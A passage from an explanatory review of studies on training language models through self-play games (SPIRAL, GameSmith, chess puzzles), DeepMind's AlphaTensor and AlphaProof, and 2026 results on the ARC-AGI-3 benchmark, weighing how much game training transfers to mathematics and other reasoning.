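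Xie and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on Snake with randomly chosen moves marked as correct. Its average across mathematics, geometry and the 3D scenes was 49.4%, close to the 49.1% before training, while training with correct labels raised the average to 62.3%. Practising the answer format alone therefore does not explain the improvement. But the game prompts contained hints written by another language model, such as advice to find the nearest apple by calculating distances. These hints brought some mathematical reasoning into the training, and the average was about three points lower without them.

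Some of the comparisons in *Play to Generalize* are less convincing. The game-trained model beat one trained on mathematics by 28.7 points on geometry, but the mathematics-trained model scored only 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, while the original model scored 45.6% on it with no extra training. The mathematics training probably disrupted how the model answered, rather than making it that much worse at geometry.

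The model's gains on other video games were also uneven. Its total score on seven Atari games that it hadn't trained on rose from 1,253 to 2,251, mostly because of higher scores in Ms. Pacman and Space Invaders, but its Breakout score fell from 9 to 0.

### Follow-up experiments in 2026

SPIRAL rewards only winning, so a model may learn tricks that work only in one game. *Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used the same three games and the same Qwen model but had GPT-4 score the written reasoning. A win counted for more if the reasoning used general ideas such as expected value, and the model earned an extra reward if its reasoning developed during the game.

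Its score rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 50% to 60% on problems from another competition, AMC 2023. These are small tests, and the AIME improvement amounts to three more problems out of 30. The gains also can't be credited to the games alone, because GPT-4 was rewarding the model for reasoning in a way that is useful in mathematics.

When Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL with its published code, the trained model scored 45% on AMC 2023, five points below the untrained one. Liu and colleagues had reported a gain of 19 points on problems from the same competition. In the rerun, SPIRAL still raised the model's score on another mathematics test by 18 points, but the improvement seems unreliable on any single test.

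*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen model on information from a search, including rankings of possible moves and their consequences. The model's win rate in games it hadn't trained on rose from 15% to 45%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%. The researchers take a "conditional" view of transfer because the results depended on the model and its setup.

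The starting score of 24.1% is about eight points below the 32.4% average that *SPIRAL* reports for the same untrained model on what appear to be the same six tests. This gap suggests that a base model's score depends heavily on how researchers prompt it and grade its answers. The gap is also large compared with the gains in these studies, so some of the improvement after game training could come from the model answering more consistently.

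Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, ran the most useful comparison. They had a language model write 26 new games, checked the code automatically, and added the three from SPIRAL. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then played these games against itself, and the smaller Qwen model learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. Other copies of the smaller model trained on the same amount of text from the same larger model, but with different content:

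| What the model learned to imitate | Average on 13 tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 45.5% |
| Moves from the games, without the reasoning | 28.8% |
| Reasoning and moves from the three SPIRAL games | 60.6% |
| Reasoning about logic, spatial and mathematical problems | 60.8% |
| Reasoning and moves from the larger set of games | 62.5% |

Training on ordinary reasoning problems serves as an active control, and here too it produced most of the gain seen with games. The model gained 15.3 points from these problems and 17.0 from the larger set of games. Games helped more in mathematics, where the model trained on them scored 45.7%, compared with 40.6% for the model trained on ordinary problems. Another model, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407, benefited more from the ordinary problems, which raised its average from 43.1% to 53.7%. The larger set of games raised it to 47.9%, and the SPIRAL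 games slightly lowered it.

Li and colleagues then had the smaller Qwen model play against itself, which raised its average from 62.5% to 64.9%. This extra gain was much smaller, but it didn't depend on copying the larger model.

### Whether the games teach anything new

The games may mostly bring out abilities the model already had. Qwen3-4B-Base's training data included a great deal of mathematics, but the model hasn't been trained to work through a problem carefully and give a clear answer. Almost any training that rewards careful reasoning might help it apply the mathematics it has already learned.

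The results for other models fit this explanation. SPIRAL improved two more base models by about 8 and 10 points. It added only 2.0 points to a Llama model already trained to follow instructions, and 1.4 to a DeepSeek model already trained to reason. The Llama and DeepSeek models probably had less unused ability to bring out.

The tests of factual knowledge support the same conclusion. In *GameSmith*, the Qwen model's average on two tests of academic subjects rose from 42.9% to 49.6%. The games contain no chemistry or biology, so any facts it used must have come from its earlier training. The model's overall average rose steeply over only roughly the first 1,000 recorded games and then stayed about the same, which would be surprising if it were learning mathematics from scratch.

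The content of the training still matters. Xie and colleagues' model gained almost nothing from training on random labels, and Li and colleagues' model did better when the same number of recorded games came from a wider range. Its average rose from 59.1% with four families of games to 63.5% with 23. A model may therefore learn from some games when to use a method such as case analysis, even if it could already use that method. None of these experiments can fully separate learning a new habit of reasoning from using an old one more often.

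### Language models that train on chess

If training mainly brings out existing knowledge, it should work badly for a game the model hardly understands. Hwang, Lee and colleagues found this with chess in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025). They trained three small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. One version of the training rewarded only the correct move, while another used DeepMind's chess transformer to grade every move by the chance of winning after it.

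The graded rewards usually worked better, but all the models levelled off at about 25 to 30% of puzzles solved. For comparison, a chess network rated 1800 solves 66.5%, and the network that graded the moves solves 95.4%. Before the reward training, the researchers also trained two of the models on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning written by OpenAI's o3. These models then wrote more thorough explanations but still levelled off, and the Llama model got worse.

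The researchers next tested how well the original models understood the game. They gave each model a position in standard chess notation and up to five legal moves, and asked it to write down the resulting position. Every model scored 0%. When the models had to choose the better of two moves, the best one was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly strengthens what a model already knows and can't make up for a lack of chess knowledge. Their evidence supports this for small models and a modest amount of training, but it doesn't show that language models can't learn chess. They cite one that reached a rating of 1788 after learning from a huge collection of complete games. The 0% is also a harsh measure, because a single wrong character in the notation makes an answer wrong.

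Chess training can apparently help a language model with other tasks even if its chess stays weak. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that a Qwen3-8B model trained on chess improved on competition mathematics and programming problems. Such gains therefore do not prove that a model has learned deep strategy, and may come from practice at reasoning step by step.

These results provide little evidence about what AlphaZero or KataGo could do outside their games. Neither program was trained on mathematical text or other material from outside its game, so neither has wider knowledge that game training could bring out.

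### Self-play and search applied to other problems

DeepMind applied the method behind AlphaZero outside games with AlphaTensor (2022), which looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, or grids of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven.

AlphaTensor turns the search for such shortcuts into a single-player game. The game starts from a three-dimensional grid of numbers describing the matrix multiplication. Each move subtracts a pattern that corresponds to one multiplication of individual numbers, and the player tries to reduce the grid to zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor chooses its moves with a network and tree search, as AlphaZero does. For 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a method with 47 multiplications, compared with 49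 when Strassen's method is applied twice.

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, treats a mathematical proof as a game. The position is what remains to be proved, and a move is a step in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs automatically. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A separate DeepMind system solved a fourth, and their combined score was at the silver-medal level. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took days.

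Neither AlphaTensor nor AlphaProof used any skill learned from Go or chess. AlphaTensor trained its network on the matrix game, and AlphaProof started from a language model and trained on mathematical problems. DeepMind's researchers reused the training method, but they had to find a way to describe each new problem as a game. The method suited these problems because, as in chess, a computer can apply every move exactly and check the result.

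### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation co-founded by François Chollet, tests how well AI systems cope with games they haven't seen before. The systems get no instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of the games.

The foundation's reports show that scores rose very quickly in 2026. When it released the test in March, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and sends the model's moves back.

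On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which included features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps as it plays. The foundation treats the 62.7% score as the fair comparison with other models. The higher score suggests that trouble keeping track of a long game accounted for much of Astra's weaker result, and it shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model.

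AI systems are clearly no longer helpless in unfamiliar games, but Claude and GPT-6 Astra are broadly trained models that have learned from vast amounts of text and other material. KataGo couldn't take the ARC-AGI-3 test, because its network accepts only Go positions. Someone could build a similar program for one of the test's games and train it by self-play, but that would require giving it the rules and letting it practise, and the test is meant to show what a system can do without either.

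ARC-AGI-3 also measures transfer in the opposite direction from SPIRAL, testing how well broad training prepares a model for new games. The results fit the view that narrow training is a large part of what limits programs like AlphaZero, but they can't confirm it, because the new models also differ from AlphaZero in size, design and how they reason before acting.
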